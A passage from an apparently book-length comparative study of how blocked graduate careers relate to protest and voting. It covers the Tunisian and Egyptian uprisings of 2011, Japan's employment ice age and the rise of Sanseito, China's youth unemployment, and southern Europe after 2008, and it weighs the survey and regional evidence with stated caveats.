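On 17 December 2010 Mohamed Bouazizi, a fruit seller in the Tunisian town of Sidi Bouzid, set himself on fire after a dispute with local officials. Protests spread from the provinces to the capital, and President Zine El Abidine Ben Ali fled on 14 January 2011. Egyptians began mass demonstrations on 25 January and forced out President Hosni Mubarak on 11 February. A false rumour that Bouazizi was a university graduate spread widely and suited the common view that jobless graduates had made these revolutions. Pollsters later interviewed both protesters and people who had stayed at home, so researchers can test that view by comparing the two groups, which was not possible with the lists of Sri Lankan suspects.

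### A shrinking promise

Egypt guaranteed public-sector jobs to secondary school and university graduates from the early 1960s, according to *Labor Market Effects of Public Employment Guarantee* by Elkhateeb, Elmallakh and colleagues. In Egypt and Tunisia, the public sector supplied 75–80% of the jobs that educated newcomers to the labor market found in the mid-1970s, but 25–35% by the 2010s, according to IZA World of Labor's *Public employment in the Middle East and North Africa*.

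Meanwhile the number of candidates grew quickly. Between 1980 and 2010 average schooling among people aged 15 and over rose from 3.3 years to 7.3 in Tunisia and from 2.7 to 7.1 in Egypt, according to figures in Campante and Chor (2012), *Why was the Arab World Poised for Revolution?* A smaller share of a much larger group did not necessarily mean fewer posts, and Tunisia's public sector was still expanding, but more slowly than its labour force. The route became more crowded each year in both countries, though neither closed it by edict as China did in 1905.

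On the eve of the revolution, about 140,000 Tunisians entered the labour market each year, but employers created only 80,000 to 85,000 jobs. Unemployment was 30% among young people and 44% among university graduates aged 18 to 29, according to *Explaining Divergent Revolutionary Coalitions* (Beissinger, Jamal and Mazur, 2015). In Egypt, 17% of people aged 15 to 29 were out of work and looking for it in 2006, partly because many were waiting for a public-sector job. The alternatives were poor, and only a third of young wage workers had a legal contract, according to *The gendered effects of labour market experiences on marriage timing in Egypt* (Salem, 2016).

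### Waithood

In Egypt a man generally needs a job to marry, and most Egyptians expect both men and women to marry before they leave home, have sex or raise children. Singerman, in *The Financial Burdens of Marriage*, used "wait adulthood" for the years in which people past adolescence stay dependent on their families because they cannot yet marry. Later writers shortened it to "waithood" and often use it for the whole wait for work, a home and marriage.

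In *Marriage and Divorce in Egypt*, Singerman drew on a survey of 105 recent marriages in 1999, which cost an average of about $6,000, or eleven times annual household spending per person. Salem estimates that a groom would have to save all his earnings for three and a half years to pay his share, and a bride all of hers for about seven months. In Salem's data, the typical man married at 28.7, roughly ten years after leaving school, while women married about five years after leaving school. Men with public-sector jobs tended to marry sooner, but work made no clear difference to when women married.

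The wait for marriage was long, but in Egypt it had stopped growing by 2011. In *Evaluating the impact of housing market liberalization on the timing of marriage*, Assaad, Krafft and Rolando (2021) found that the median age of marriage was about 27 for Egyptian men born in the early 1960s, rose to about 29 for those born between 1966 and 1971, and fell back to 27 among younger men. Assaad and colleagues credit a 1996 law that freed new tenancies from rent control. Young people married sooner after the reform in districts where more of the rented housing came under the new law. Part of the delay therefore came from a shortage of flats, a separate problem from the shortage of government posts. In Tunisia, by contrast, the age of marriage rose substantially over several cohorts.

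### The case that schooling and poor prospects caused the protests

Campante and Chor argue that more schooling leads to protest when good jobs do not come with it. They compared countries by gains in schooling from 1980 to 2010 and average unemployment in 2005–09. Tunisia, Egypt, Yemen and Iran were above the median on both. Qatar, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates had very low unemployment and no mass protests, although their oil wealth could explain both.

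They then turned to the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes, for 2005–07. It asked people whether they would never attend a lawful demonstration (scored 0), might do so (1) or had done so (2). Campante and Chor averaged the answers of people with at least some secondary education in 40 countries:

| | High unemployment | Low unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| Large gains in schooling | 0.85 | 0.74 |
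| Small gains in schooling | 0.76 | 0.73 |

Only the countries with both conditions stand out. Voting, which takes much less effort, showed no such pattern. But the gap is about a tenth of a point on a two-point scale, the groups average only about ten countries each, and many of the people who account for the gap said only that they might demonstrate.

Campante and Chor's other test used changes of national leader in 70 countries between 1990 and 2009. The coefficients imply that extra schooling made a change of leader more likely only where unemployment was above roughly 11%, and less likely below that. Most of these countries held elections that could replace the leader, so a change was often peaceful. Of 19 countries outside the Middle East with large schooling gains and high unemployment, 13 changed leader between 2005 and 2009. Of the eight such countries in the Middle East, only Iran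 and Iraq did. Campante and Chor suggest that pressure which elections release elsewhere built up under Arab autocrats. This is plausible, but it makes autocracy a large part of the explanation. They named Kazakhstan as another autocracy with large schooling gains and high unemployment. It had deadly unrest in January 2022, but that was a decade later and began with a rise in fuel prices.

Campante and Chor use opportunity cost in their explanation, but reverse the usual prediction that educated people rebel late. Suppose a week of protest costs a graduate 100 pounds in lost earnings and a labourer 40. If a slump cuts all earnings by 70%, the graduate's cost falls by 70 pounds and the labourer's by 28, so the graduate's behaviour should change more. Campante and Chor add that schooling makes people better at politics as well as at work. They accept that people were also angry, but point out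 that angry people can be apathetic.

In a larger follow-up, *The People Want the Fall of the Regime* (2014), Campante and Chor used answers from more than 190,000 people in 84 countries to predict each person's income from education, age, sex and family circumstances. Educated people who earned less than predicted were more likely to demonstrate, strike, boycott or occupy buildings. The effect was modest. A large shortfall in income widened the gap in protest between graduates and people who had not finished primary school by about 5% of a standard deviation in the basic model and about 20% in a fuller one. They could not establish causation, since people with strong political views might both protest more and earn less.

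The follow-up matters for Tunisia and Egypt because people can work full time and still earn less than expected. Campante and Chor's argument applies to people in disappointing jobs as much as to people without jobs, so it can hold even if the unemployed did not protest in unusual numbers.

### The case against: the unemployed were not unusually active

Unemployment was high but not rising when the protests began. The average rate across the Arab countries in 2010 was the lowest in a series that starts in 1991, and Tunisia's had fallen fairly steadily for decades. Years of high unemployment could still have fed discontent, but they cannot explain why the revolts came that winter.

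Two surveys allow a direct comparison of protest among people with and without work. In the third wave of the Arab Barometer, a series of opinion surveys, over 14,000 people in twelve countries were asked between December 2012 and March 2014 whether they had joined the protests of 2011 and 2012. In the sixth wave of the World Values Survey, about 10,000 people in eight Arab countries were asked about peaceful demonstrations in the past year. The figures below come from regressions that adjust for age, sex, education, country and whether people lived in a town. A figure of 1.20 means the odds of protesting were 20% higher for the unemployed than for people working full time.

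| Group | Arab Barometer | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 1.06 (14,173 people) | 1.20 (9,331) |
| Aged 18 to 35 | 1.22 (7,072) | 1.26 (4,707) |
| More than secondary education | 0.95 (3,984) | 1.20 (2,123) |

None of the six differences is statistically significant at the 5% level. The samples are also less informative than they look, because they include students, housewives and pensioners, and only about 1,800 people in the Arab Barometer and 900 in the World Values Survey were unemployed.

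The result for all adults is fairly solid. Using low income as a stand-in for joblessness, which avoids the difficulty of defining unemployment where many people work informally, gives no more support to the idea that the unemployed protested more. For the educated, the data are too thin to show much. The Arab Barometer figure is compatible with the jobless having odds of protesting anywhere from about 30% lower to 30% higher than those of people with jobs. The result for young people deserves more attention than "not significant" suggests. In both surveys, the young unemployed had higher odds of protesting, and if the surveys measured the same thing, pooling them would give odds about 24% higher, which would be significant at the 5% level. But most of the World Values Survey interviews took place in 2013 and 2014 and so concerned later demonstrations.

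In Egypt, Libya, Tunisia and Yemen combined, people with full-time jobs had about 30% higher odds of protesting than the unemployed. Most of this difference came from Libya, and there was none in Tunisia. In the other eight countries, the unemployed had about 39% higher odds. The jobless may be prominent in small protests but less so once a protest grows into a revolution and employed people join.

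Unemployed people rated their living conditions relative to other people's about 0.2 points lower on a five-point scale than people with full-time jobs did, and their satisfaction with life about 0.7 points lower on a ten-point scale. But dissatisfied people were no more likely to protest than satisfied ones, which does not fit well with relative deprivation theory. Interest in politics was a much better predictor. Each extra point on a four-point scale of political interest raised the odds of protesting by 67% in the Arab Barometer.

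Boredom with politics seems to have kept many of the villagers of Marienthal at home, but it doesn't explain very well why the unemployed stayed at home here. The unemployed were less interested in politics by only 0.03 points in one survey and 0.07 in the other, and neither difference was significant. Differences that small would lower their odds of protesting by 2 or 3%.

A further weakness is that the Arab Barometer recorded whether people had jobs when it interviewed them, two years or more after the revolutions began. Someone who marched while unemployed in January 2011 and found work in 2012 counts as an employed protester, which would hide part of any real difference. Surveys from 2011, when memories were fresher and fewer people had changed job status, gave broadly similar results for Tunisia and Egypt.

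### Who took part in each country

Beissinger and colleagues used the earlier Arab Barometer surveys, carried out in Egypt in June 2011 and in Tunisia that autumn. Of about 1,200 people interviewed in each country, 98 Egyptians and 192 Tunisians said they had taken part in the protests.

| | Egypt: all adults | Egypt: participants | Tunisia: all adults | Tunisia: participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
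| Middle-class jobs | 25% | 55% | 19% | 30% |
| Manual workers | 10% | 9% | 14% | 17% |
| Students | 3% | 3% | 9% | 19% |
| Unemployed | 5% | 5% | 18% | 22% |
| Aged 18–24 | 13% | 13% | 19% | 35% |
| Aged 35–44 | 22% | 29% | 20% | 16% |

The Egyptian figure for the unemployed is based on about five people, so it can only rule out that the unemployed played a very large role. It is clearer that Egypt's protesters were mostly established, middle-class adults, while Tunisia's were younger and came from several classes.

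Beissinger and colleagues attribute the difference to what each government had done. Mubarak's governments cut the real pay of civil servants, sold state firms and let public services deteriorate, which hurt people who already had careers. Government employees made up 21% of the protesters, compared with about 13% of the sample. These Egyptians were more like the Luddites than like blocked entrants, because they were defending the value of positions they already held. In Tunisia the harm fell more heavily on the young and on the neglected interior, where the protests began.

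The men who had waited longest to marry, born between 1966 and 1971, were 39 to 45 when Egypt's revolution started. That range overlaps with the most over-represented age group, but this is probably a coincidence, since nearly all of these men would have married by then.

Organisation may explain the participants' ages just as well as grievance does. Mubarak had tolerated some independent associations, while Ben Ali had suppressed them. In Egypt, 43% of participants belonged to a union, charity or similar group, against 19% in Tunisia, and most of the Egyptian members were over 35. In Tunisia, 36% of participants got their news of the revolution mainly online, compared with 14% in Egypt. Young Egyptians may have been just as angry as their elders but were less likely to belong to a group they could march with.

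When asked why people had protested, 77% of Tunisian participants and 67% of Egyptian participants put the economy among the two main reasons. Corruption came next, at 60% and 56%. Half of the Tunisians and 29% of the Egyptians named civil and political freedom. The question was about citizens in general, so the answers are only a rough guide to participants' own motives. In a poll cited by Campante and Chor, 64% of Egyptian protesters said their main motive was low living standards or a lack of jobs. But 28% of the poll's respondents claimed to have protested, compared with 8% in the Arab Barometer, so many of them may have exaggerated their part. In both countries people directed their anger at the ruler and those around him. Privatisation in Tunisia had enriched families close to the president, and many Egyptians objected to Mubarak's son Gamal as his likely successor.

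Beissinger and colleagues object that Campante and Chor's theory would predict the same kind of protester in both countries, since both had rising education and weak job markets. This is a fair criticism of the theory as an explanation of who protested, but it does less to weaken the claim that countries with these conditions are more prone to protest.

### Whether the two sides conflict

In Tunisia, Beissinger and colleagues found that unemployed people with at least secondary education had odds of taking part 2.5 times those of a comparison group. That group was everyone outside the middle class, manual work, study and unemployment, including housewives. Against the same group, the odds were 3.6 times as high for students, 3.2 for people in middle-class jobs, 1.7 for manual workers and 1.2 for the unemployed with less schooling. Educated jobless Tunisians were thus more active than most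 people outside the labour force and, if anything, less active than people in middle-class jobs. This is consistent with the finding that the jobless were no more active than people with jobs. Educated jobless people made up at most 16% of participants.

Campante and Chor's evidence is also compatible with the surveys. They compare countries with good and bad prospects, and people who earn more or less than their education would predict, while the surveys compare people with and without jobs in the same country. If poor prospects make everyone in a country more likely to protest, protest will be more common there, but the unemployed will not stand out from people with jobs.

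People who were not unemployed could share this grievance. A clerk might have a jobless daughter living at home, and a student could see what had happened to last year's graduates. A graduate in an informal job counted as employed even if he had not entered the career he prepared for. After Ben Ali fell, 60% of Tunisians named unemployment as one of the country's two biggest problems, far more than could have been unemployed themselves. This shows that the concern was widespread, but not that it led people to protest.

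To test whether the shortage of jobs led people to protest, researchers would need to know whether each person had work at the time of the uprising, what they had trained for, and whether anyone in their household was looking for a job. If the grievance spreads through families, employed people with a jobless relative should have been more likely to protest than similar people without one. If it comes from disappointing work, graduates driving taxis should have been more likely to protest than graduates teaching in schools. If the data showed neither difference, the shortage of jobs would look more like a complaint that protesters shared with everyone else than a reason for joining.

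The date each person joined would matter too. In *The Process of Revolutionary Protest*, Barrie combined survey data, interviews and a record of protest events in Tunisia, and found that the characteristics of participants and protest sites changed significantly as the uprising grew. Unemployed young people could have been over-represented during the first week in Sidi Bouzid but hard to pick out by the time crowds filled Tunis. A survey that records only whether someone took part would miss this change.

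## Japan's "employment ice age" and China's graduates in the 2020s

Many young people in Japan from the early 1990s and in China in the 2020s could not get the jobs they had prepared for, but neither country has had an uprising like those in Tunisia and Egypt. Japan is a democracy and China a one-party state, so neither type of political system can by itself explain both cases.

### Japan's once-a-year hiring

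Large Japanese employers fill most of their permanent posts once a year with people straight from school or university. Kondo (2023), in *Scars of the Job Market "Ice-Age"*, describes how many firms strongly prefer new graduates, so high schools match their pupils with employers, while university students apply for themselves in a separate market. This system lets young people with no experience get steady jobs with regular pay rises. But someone who graduates in a year when companies are not hiring cannot easily try again, because next year's places go to next year's graduates.

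After Japan's asset-price bubble burst in 1991, companies saved money by hiring fewer newcomers, because dismissing permanent staff was costly. Job offers per graduating student fell from 2.86 in 1991 to below 1 in 2000, according to The Japan Times' *employment ice age generation needs support* (2019). About 120,000 people left high school or university in 2000 without finding a job. The "employment ice age generation" is usually defined as those who finished their education between 1993 and 2004, and the World Economic Forum (2025) puts it at 17 to 20 million people.

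Many took part-time or temporary work, and the number of these "freeters" peaked at 2.17 million in 2003, according to the Japan Economic Foundation. Permanent work had become much harder to get, but even in the early 2000s, about 70% of young men who went no further than high school found a permanent full-time job.

### How long the damage lasted

*Long-Term Effects of a Recession at Labor Market Entry* (Genda, Kondo and Ohta, 2010) compared men who entered work in good and bad years in Japan and the United States. High unemployment at graduation did lasting harm to less-educated Japanese men, but only temporary harm to similar American men. For Japanese men who started work straight after high school, each extra percentage point of unemployment at graduation reduced earnings by 6–7% over the next 12 years. At that rate, the rise in Japan's unemployment from 2.2% in 1992 to 5.4% in 2002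 would imply a loss of about a fifth, but this is only a rough guide because an estimate from smaller differences may not scale up.

Genda and colleagues attributed the persistence to hiring through schools and to the rules on dismissal. Kondo later extended the analysis to men who graduated as late as 2013 and found that those who started work after 2004, when hiring was recovering, neither earned more nor had more secure jobs than those who started in the worst years of the ice age. The unemployment rate in their graduation year no longer made a statistically significant difference. Kondo thinks the long recession changed the youth labour market permanently, so the people who started work before 1993 may have been the exception.

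Employment gaps between cohorts mostly closed within 10 to 15 years, with about 90% of high-school leavers and over 95% of more educated men employed. Earnings gaps did not close within 15 years.

Many in the ice-age generation also married and left home later, or never did. Japan's Statistics Bureau estimated that about 16% of people aged 35 to 44 were single and living with their parents in 2016, compared with about 6% in 1990. Insecure work probably contributed, since men in such jobs are much less likely to marry. But the share had already risen during the boom of the 1980s, so the ice age cannot be the only cause.

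### Staying away from elections

Most of the ice-age cohort did not vote as young adults. The table tracks three groups across lower house elections about ten years apart, using figures from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Each cell gives the group's turnout and, in brackets, how many percentage points it was above or below overall turnout.

| Born about | In their twenties | In their thirties | In their forties |
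|---|---|---|---|
| 1954–63 | 54.1% (−13.9) | 68.5% (+1.2) | 64.7% (+4.9) |
| 1974–84 | 35.6% (−24.2) | 42.1% (−10.6) | 52.7% (−1.2) |
| 1985–94 | 32.6% (−20.1) | 45.7% (−8.2) | not yet |

The group born between 1954 and 1963 was voting more than average by its thirties, while the ice-age group had still not reached the average in its forties. This is partly because the population's ageing raises the average, since older people vote more. Turnout also fell at every age. Between 1990 and 1996, it dropped from 57.8% to 36.4% among people in their twenties and from 87.2% to 77.3% among those in their sixties. The group born after 1984 looks almost as detached, although many of them started work after hiring had recovered. They too may have had poor prospects, as Kondo's results suggest, or something unrelated to work may have kept young people from voting.

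The cohort did not disengage from politics permanently. Turnout among people in their twenties rose to 49.5% in 2009, when voters voted out the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), which had governed Japan for most of the time since 1955.

Protests were small. The best known was a camp in a Tokyo park over the New Year of 2009, where about 500 people, many of them laid-off temporary workers, came for food and shelter. In 2007 Tomohiro Akagi, a 31-year-old freeter, published an essay in which he said he hoped for war because it might shake up a society in which he had no chance. He resented older people with secure jobs and the left-wing politicians who defended them. Like the young man in Marienthal who expected capitalism to collapse, he had radical opinions but no movement behind him.

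### Sanseito and other new parties

An organisation that wanted such voters arrived later. Sohei Kamiya founded Sanseito in 2020, and the party won 12.55% of the national list vote in the upper house election of July 2025. It campaigned against immigration under the slogan "Japanese First", as Ryall (2025) describes in *What is behind the rise of the 'Japanese First' far-right?*. The Democratic Party for the People, which promised to raise workers' take-home pay, also did well. The Association for Promoting Fair Elections (2026) surveyed voters afterwards:

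| Age | Sanseito | Democratic Party for the People | LDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 15.8% | 28.9% | 9.6% |
| 30s | 18.8% | 15.3% | 11.1% |
| 40s | 17.9% | 14.9% | 19.0% |
| 50s | 11.9% | 11.9% | 22.4% |
| 60s | 7.6% | 9.5% | 27.1% |
| 70s | 5.4% | 6.5% | 32.7% |
| 80 and over | 2.5% | 5.0% | 51.3% |

The ice-age generation was then about 39 to 55 years old. The Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan's *it happened here* connects Sanseito's support among people in their thirties and forties with memories of the collapse of lifetime employment. The figures partly fit this explanation. If Kondo is right, the important divide is between people who started work before 1993 and everyone younger, and Sanseito's support starts to fall among people in their fifties. But its voters under 30 are too young to remember the collapse. The party also recruits heavily through social media, according to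 *Japan’s Far Right Is Courting Young Voters* (Chang, 2026), and this would produce much the same age pattern. The survey included only 195 voters in their forties, so small differences between age groups mean little.

People's current jobs made almost no difference to their support for Sanseito, which won 14.2% of permanent employees and 13.2% of temporary, part-time and contract staff. It did slightly better among university graduates than among people who had finished at high school. These results are hard to reconcile with the view of a sociologist quoted in La Brèche's *Japon : le parti Sanseitō ou la menace d'une bascule populiste* (2026), who describes the party's voters as discontented people on the margins who seldom used to vote. The survey would miss some of these voters, since they are less likely to answer questionnaires. It also records only people's present jobs, so a man who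 spent ten years as a temp before getting a permanent post counts as a permanent employee.

Sanseito's list vote fell to 7.44% in the lower house election of February 2026. By then the LDP had chosen Sanae Takaichi, from its nationalist wing, as leader. The LDP won the largest share of voters without a party, 25.0%, according to Jiji Press' *25 Pct of Nonpartisan Voters Back LDP in Proportional Representation* (2026). Team Mirai, a new party focused mainly on technology, won 11.4% of them. Voters' attachment to Sanseito was evidently weak, and discontented voters could return to the governing party within seven months.

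Immigration, Sanseito's target, also had little to do with the original problem. Companies stopped hiring the class of 2000 because of a recession and the cost of dismissing older staff, at a time when Japan had far fewer foreign workers than it has now.

### China's youth unemployment figures

China's unemployment rate for people aged 16 to 24 reached a record 21.3% in June 2023. That August, the National Bureau of Statistics stopped publishing the rate, saying the method needed improving. It resumed with the figure for December 2023, using a new method that leaves out students. Under the old method, students looking for part-time work counted as unemployed. The December rate was 14.9%, but the drop from 21.3% does not show how much the job market had improved, because the two figures measure different groups.

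The new series has also risen since. It reached 18.9% in August 2025 and again in August 2026, its highest level so far (Cheng, *China's Youth Unemployment Hits Record High*, 2026). August is usually the worst month because the summer's graduates have just started looking for work. By October 2026 the rate was 17.2%, compared with 7.3% at ages 25 to 29 and 3.9% at ages 30 to 59 (TMTPost, *国家统计局发布2026年10月份分年龄组失业率数据*, 2026). Newcomers to the job market are hit hardest, as they were in Japan. The lower rate in the late twenties suggests that many eventually find work, though perhaps not the kind they trained for.

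Zhang Dandan, an economist at Peking University, calculated in 2023 that China's youth unemployment rate that March would have been as high as 46.5%, rather than 19.7%, if it had counted about 16 million young people who were neither studying nor seeking work. This is an upper limit, because some of them were ill, caring for relatives or deciding what to do next.

### Lying flat and the rush for state jobs

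The term "lying flat" (*tang ping*) spread in 2021 after Luo Huazhong, a former factory worker, wrote online about living on very little and working only occasionally, which he presented as a sensible response to overwork. Censors soon removed much of the discussion. Unlike the apathy of Marienthal, lying flat can be a choice, and some people who do it have jobs but refuse to work hard at them. It may also be hard to sustain. EconoTimes' *China's Youth Joblessness Stands at 18%* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that some young people who had moved to Dali, a scenic city in the south-west, to get away from work were looking for jobs again.

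Others have competed harder. About 3.7 million people qualified to sit the national civil service exam in late 2025 for some 38,100 posts, or nearly a hundred candidates per post, a ratio similar to Bangladesh's. In 2023 many graduates compared themselves online to Kong Yiji, a failed imperial exam candidate in a 1919 story by Lu Xun who is too proud of his scholar's gown to do manual work. State television urged them to take off the gown, and many replied angrily that their education was not the problem.

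Unlike in 1905, the route to a state job remains open. Each candidate has a small chance of getting one, and a record of protesting could ruin that chance. Prussia's unpaid trainee teachers had a similar reason to stay out of trouble.

### Whom young Chinese blame

The economist Scott Rozelle, the sociologist Martin Whyte and their colleague Michael Alisky compared national surveys of Chinese adults. In 2004, 2009 and 2014, people mostly blamed poverty on a lack of ability or effort. In 2023, the top explanations were unequal opportunity and an unfair economic system. The surveys cover adults of all ages, and the switch from in-person interviews to an online questionnaire may account for some of the change. Blaming the economic system is also safer than blaming the Communist Party, so the answers cannot show how far the anger extends to the government. Still, the results make self-blame a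 weaker explanation for the lack of unrest in China than it would have been in 2014.

Artificial intelligence has attracted less blame in China than in the United States. In a 2024 poll by the market research company Ipsos, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. The Chinese sample was more urban and educated than the country as a whole, but the gap is very large. In 2026 some American graduates booed speakers who praised AI. Tian (2026), in *Why Chinese youth aren’t booing AI, unlike American graduates*, argues that young Chinese are more likely to feel they can build something with it, and cites another commentator who credits a better economic outlook and more trust. Both views are opinion, and an optimistic outlook does not fit easily with the 2023 survey. Timing may be a simpler reason. Chinese youth unemployment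 reached its record only seven months after ChatGPT appeared, so young people already had other explanations for their difficulties.

### Why both countries stayed quiet

People in both countries could afford to withdraw because their families supported them. Many parents of Japan's ice-age cohort had secure jobs and homes, and many Chinese graduates are only children whose parents own a flat. But parents in Bangladesh also supported graduates while they studied for the civil service exam, and those graduates started a revolution. Family support gives people time to protest as well as to wait. In Japan, that support is running out as the parents die, and their children are approaching retirement with small pensions.

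The self-blame explanation fits Japan better. Politicians and newspapers there often stressed personal responsibility in the early 2000s, and the sociologist Masahiro Yamada had popularised the term "parasite singles" for adults who lived comfortably with their parents. Applying for jobs individually probably made each rejection feel personal.

Young Japanese often complained of a "silver democracy" in which the old outvoted them, but in 2000 this was mainly because of low turnout among the young rather than the ageing of the population. That year's census counted about 18 million people in their twenties and 15 million in their sixties. At that year's turnout, the younger group cast about 7 million votes and the older group about 12 million. Had both voted at the same rate, the young would have cast more votes. Ageing can explain why they felt outnumbered later. The size of each age group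 matters much less in China, where voters cannot replace the government.

Repression is important in China but explains very little in Japan, where few temporary workers demonstrated although they were free to. In 2018 Chinese police detained students from Marxist university societies who had gone to Shenzhen to support factory workers trying to form a union. The detentions broke up a link between students and workers before it could spread. But repression does not always prevent protest. In November 2022 young people in several Chinese cities held up blank sheets of paper in protest against Covid restrictions, and a few called on Xi Jinping to resign. The police dispersed them, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. The state could meet the protesters' main demand quickly, but it could not end a shortage of good jobs as quickly.

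Both countries have lacked organisations that recruit disappointed people, but for different reasons. Most Japanese unions belonged to one company and represented its permanent staff, so freeters had no union to join, while the Chinese state prevents independent organisations from forming. Japan also provides a rough test of whether such organisations matter, because the ice-age cohort had carried much the same grievance for over twenty years before Sanseito and similar parties gave it a political outlet. The test is imperfect because prices were also rising in 2025 after decades of barely moving, and younger voters with no memory of the ice age turned to the same parties.

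## Europe after the 2008 financial crisis: jobs, housing and votes

Young people in southern Europe reacted to a closed job market much faster than Japan's ice-age generation did. Spaniards occupied city squares in May 2011, less than three years after the financial crisis, and by 2015 new or once-marginal parties had won large shares of the vote in Spain, Greece and Italy. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, gives these figures for people aged 15 to 24:

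| | Unemployment rate, 2007 | Unemployment rate, peak year | Unemployed as a share of all young people, peak year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 23% | 58% (2013) | 17% |
| Spain | 18% | 56% (2013) | 21% |
| Italy | 20% | 43% (2014) | 12% |

The figures in the last column are much lower because they cover everyone in the age group, while the unemployment rate leaves out people who are not looking for work, most of whom are students at that age. More than half of the young Spaniards in the labour market were unemployed, but the unemployed made up about a fifth of all Spaniards their age. *Young Adult Unemployment Through the Lens of Social Media* (Urbinati, Kalimeri and colleagues, 2020) puts Italy's rate at 46% in 2014, which probably refers to the first few months of that year.

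### Spain's occupied squares

On 15 May 2011, a week before local elections, tens of thousands of people marched in Madrid, Barcelona and dozens of other Spanish cities under the slogan "Real Democracy Now". Some stayed overnight in the Puerta del Sol, Madrid's central square. After the police cleared them out, thousands more came back, and camps sprang up across the country. The Madrid camp lasted until 12 June. Newspapers called the campers *indignados*, the indignant. Youth Without Future, a student group that had marched that April, had summed up its complaint as "No home, no job, no pension, no fear". The first three were milestones young Spaniards expected to reach.

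The protesters mostly blamed politicians and bankers. They wanted a fairer electoral system and an end to corruption, and they objected to the government rescuing banks while it cut spending. Youth unemployment had already passed 40% in 2010, so it can't explain why the camps appeared that spring. The example of Cairo's Tahrir Square, which many campers cited, better explains the timing.

*Mobilization through Online Social Networks* (Anduiza, Cristancho and Sabucedo, 2014) compares people at the May march with people at other Spanish demonstrations in 2010 and 2011. The May marchers were younger, more educated and less involved in politics, and more likely to have heard about the march from friends or online than from an organisation they belonged to. This fits the idea of graduates with blocked careers turning to protest. But the study compares only protesters, so it doesn't show whether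 jobless graduates were more likely to march than graduates with jobs.

The camps did not help the left at first. In November 2011 the conservative People's Party won an absolute majority, and it then cut spending further. Podemos, a left-wing party that a group of Madrid academics helped found in January 2014, brought the protesters' complaints into elections. It won 8% in the European election that May and, with its allies, 21% in the general election of December 2015. Ciudadanos, a liberal party that also attacked corruption, won 14%. The two parties that had dominated Spanish politics took 84% of the vote between them in 2008 and 51% in 2015. Unemployment had been falling for two years by then, so the shift in votes followed the arrival of new parties more closely than the job market.

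Voters elsewhere turned to different kinds of outsider parties. In Greece, the radical-left Syriza rose from 5% of the vote in 2009 to 36% in January 2015, while the neo-Nazi Golden Dawn won 7% in 2012. In Italy, the Five Star Movement, which presented itself as neither left nor right, won about a quarter of the vote in its first general election in 2013.

### Regional unemployment and anti-establishment votes

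These national results do not show that unemployment was responsible, since many other things changed in the same years. In *The European Trust Crisis and the Rise of Populism*, Algan, Guriev and colleagues (2017) tested the link between unemployment and voting by comparing about 225 regions in 26 European countries between 2000 and 2017. They counted a party as anti-establishment if it was far-right, radical-left, populist or hostile to the EU, and many parties fit more than one category. The average regional vote share of these parties rose from 25% before the crisis to 32% after it.

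The basic method compares each region with itself over time, after allowing for changes that affected the whole of Europe. Each extra percentage point of unemployment was associated with about one more percentage point of the vote for anti-establishment parties. A simple before-and-after comparison, a form of difference-in-differences, gave almost the same result. The rise in unemployment mattered rather than its level, so a region that had long had high unemployment was less likely to turn to these parties than one that had just lost jobs. The theory of relative deprivation would predict this, because people who have recently had work expect to have it.

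The link between unemployment and votes for these parties was strongest in southern Europe and weak in the north and centre. In the east, each extra percentage point of unemployment went with about half a point more of the vote for them. When Algan and colleagues left out the quarter of regions where unemployment rose most, the effect fell to about half a point and was no longer statistically significant. An ordinary recession may therefore have little effect on this kind of voting.

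The effect of unemployment on voting also varied by region. In southern Europe, higher unemployment went with more votes for the radical left. In the formerly communist countries, the radical left lost votes where unemployment rose, and the far right gained somewhat. Job losses could therefore help either side, depending on which was already discredited.

To test whether unemployment caused the change in votes, Algan and colleagues used each region's reliance on construction before 2008 as an instrumental variable. Regions that relied heavily on construction lost more jobs when the property boom ended. Each percentage-point rise in unemployment explained by the construction slump added 1.3 to 2.4 points to the anti-establishment vote in the before-and-after comparison, and 2 to 4.4 points in their larger set of elections.

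The highest of these estimates, a 4.4-point shift in the vote for each point of unemployment, can't be right as a general rule. Greek unemployment rose from 9% in 2007 to 27% in 2013, which at that rate would have moved 79% of voters. The one-for-one estimate fits better. Unemployment in southern Europe roughly doubled from 8 or 9%, and the average anti-establishment vote there rose by about 10 points.

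The same method gives even stranger results for the United Kingdom's 2016 referendum on leaving the EU. Algan and colleagues estimate that each point of construction-driven unemployment added between 12 and 17 points to the Leave vote. Unemployment had risen by about 2 points in the average district, so the rise would account for between 24 and 35 of the 52 points that Leave won. More likely, a reliance on construction also affected votes in other ways. Algan and colleagues checked whether corruption, education or immigration could explain the link and found no sign that they did. But places that had built the most could also have been left with falling house prices, and in Spain many families who could not pay their mortgages faced eviction, so some of the effect that the method attributes to unemployment could be a reaction to housing losses.

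### Whose minds changed

Algan and colleagues' election results are for places rather than individual voters, and their unemployment rate covers everyone aged 15 to 64. These data cannot show that young or jobless people cast the extra votes, and assuming so would be the ecological fallacy.

A second part of the study uses answers from about 100,000 people in the European Social Survey, which asks how far respondents trust various institutions. On a scale from 0 to 100, a 10-point rise in regional unemployment went with these changes:

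| | Aged 30 and under | Aged 31–59 | Aged 60 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the national parliament | −5.6 | −8.6 | −9.3 |
| Belief that immigrants are good for the economy | −4.7 | −7.4 | −9.4 |
| Belief that immigrants improve cultural life | −0.5 | −1.9 | −3.4 |

The age differences in trust could be due to chance, but the gap between the youngest and oldest on immigrants and the economy probably isn't. Young people suffered most from unemployment, yet their opinions shifted no more than older people's, and shifted less on immigration. Algan and colleagues suggest that older people hold more traditional values and are more sensitive to economic change. Some may also have worried about their jobless children or their own pensions, as employed Tunisians could have worried about jobless relatives in 2011. The survey is missing its latest rounds for Greece and Italy, two of the countries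 with the worst slumps.

In the survey answers, higher unemployment went with less trust in politicians, national parliaments and the European Parliament, but trust in the police and the United Nations barely changed. People evidently blamed particular institutions rather than losing faith in authority generally.

Foster and Frieden (2017), in *Crisis of Trust*, came closer to measuring the effect of a person's own job prospects. Using more than 600,000 survey responses from 2004 to 2015, they found that a person's position in the labour market strongly influenced their trust in the government, and that more educated and skilled people trusted it more. This finding doesn't separate the effect of good job prospects from the effect of education itself.

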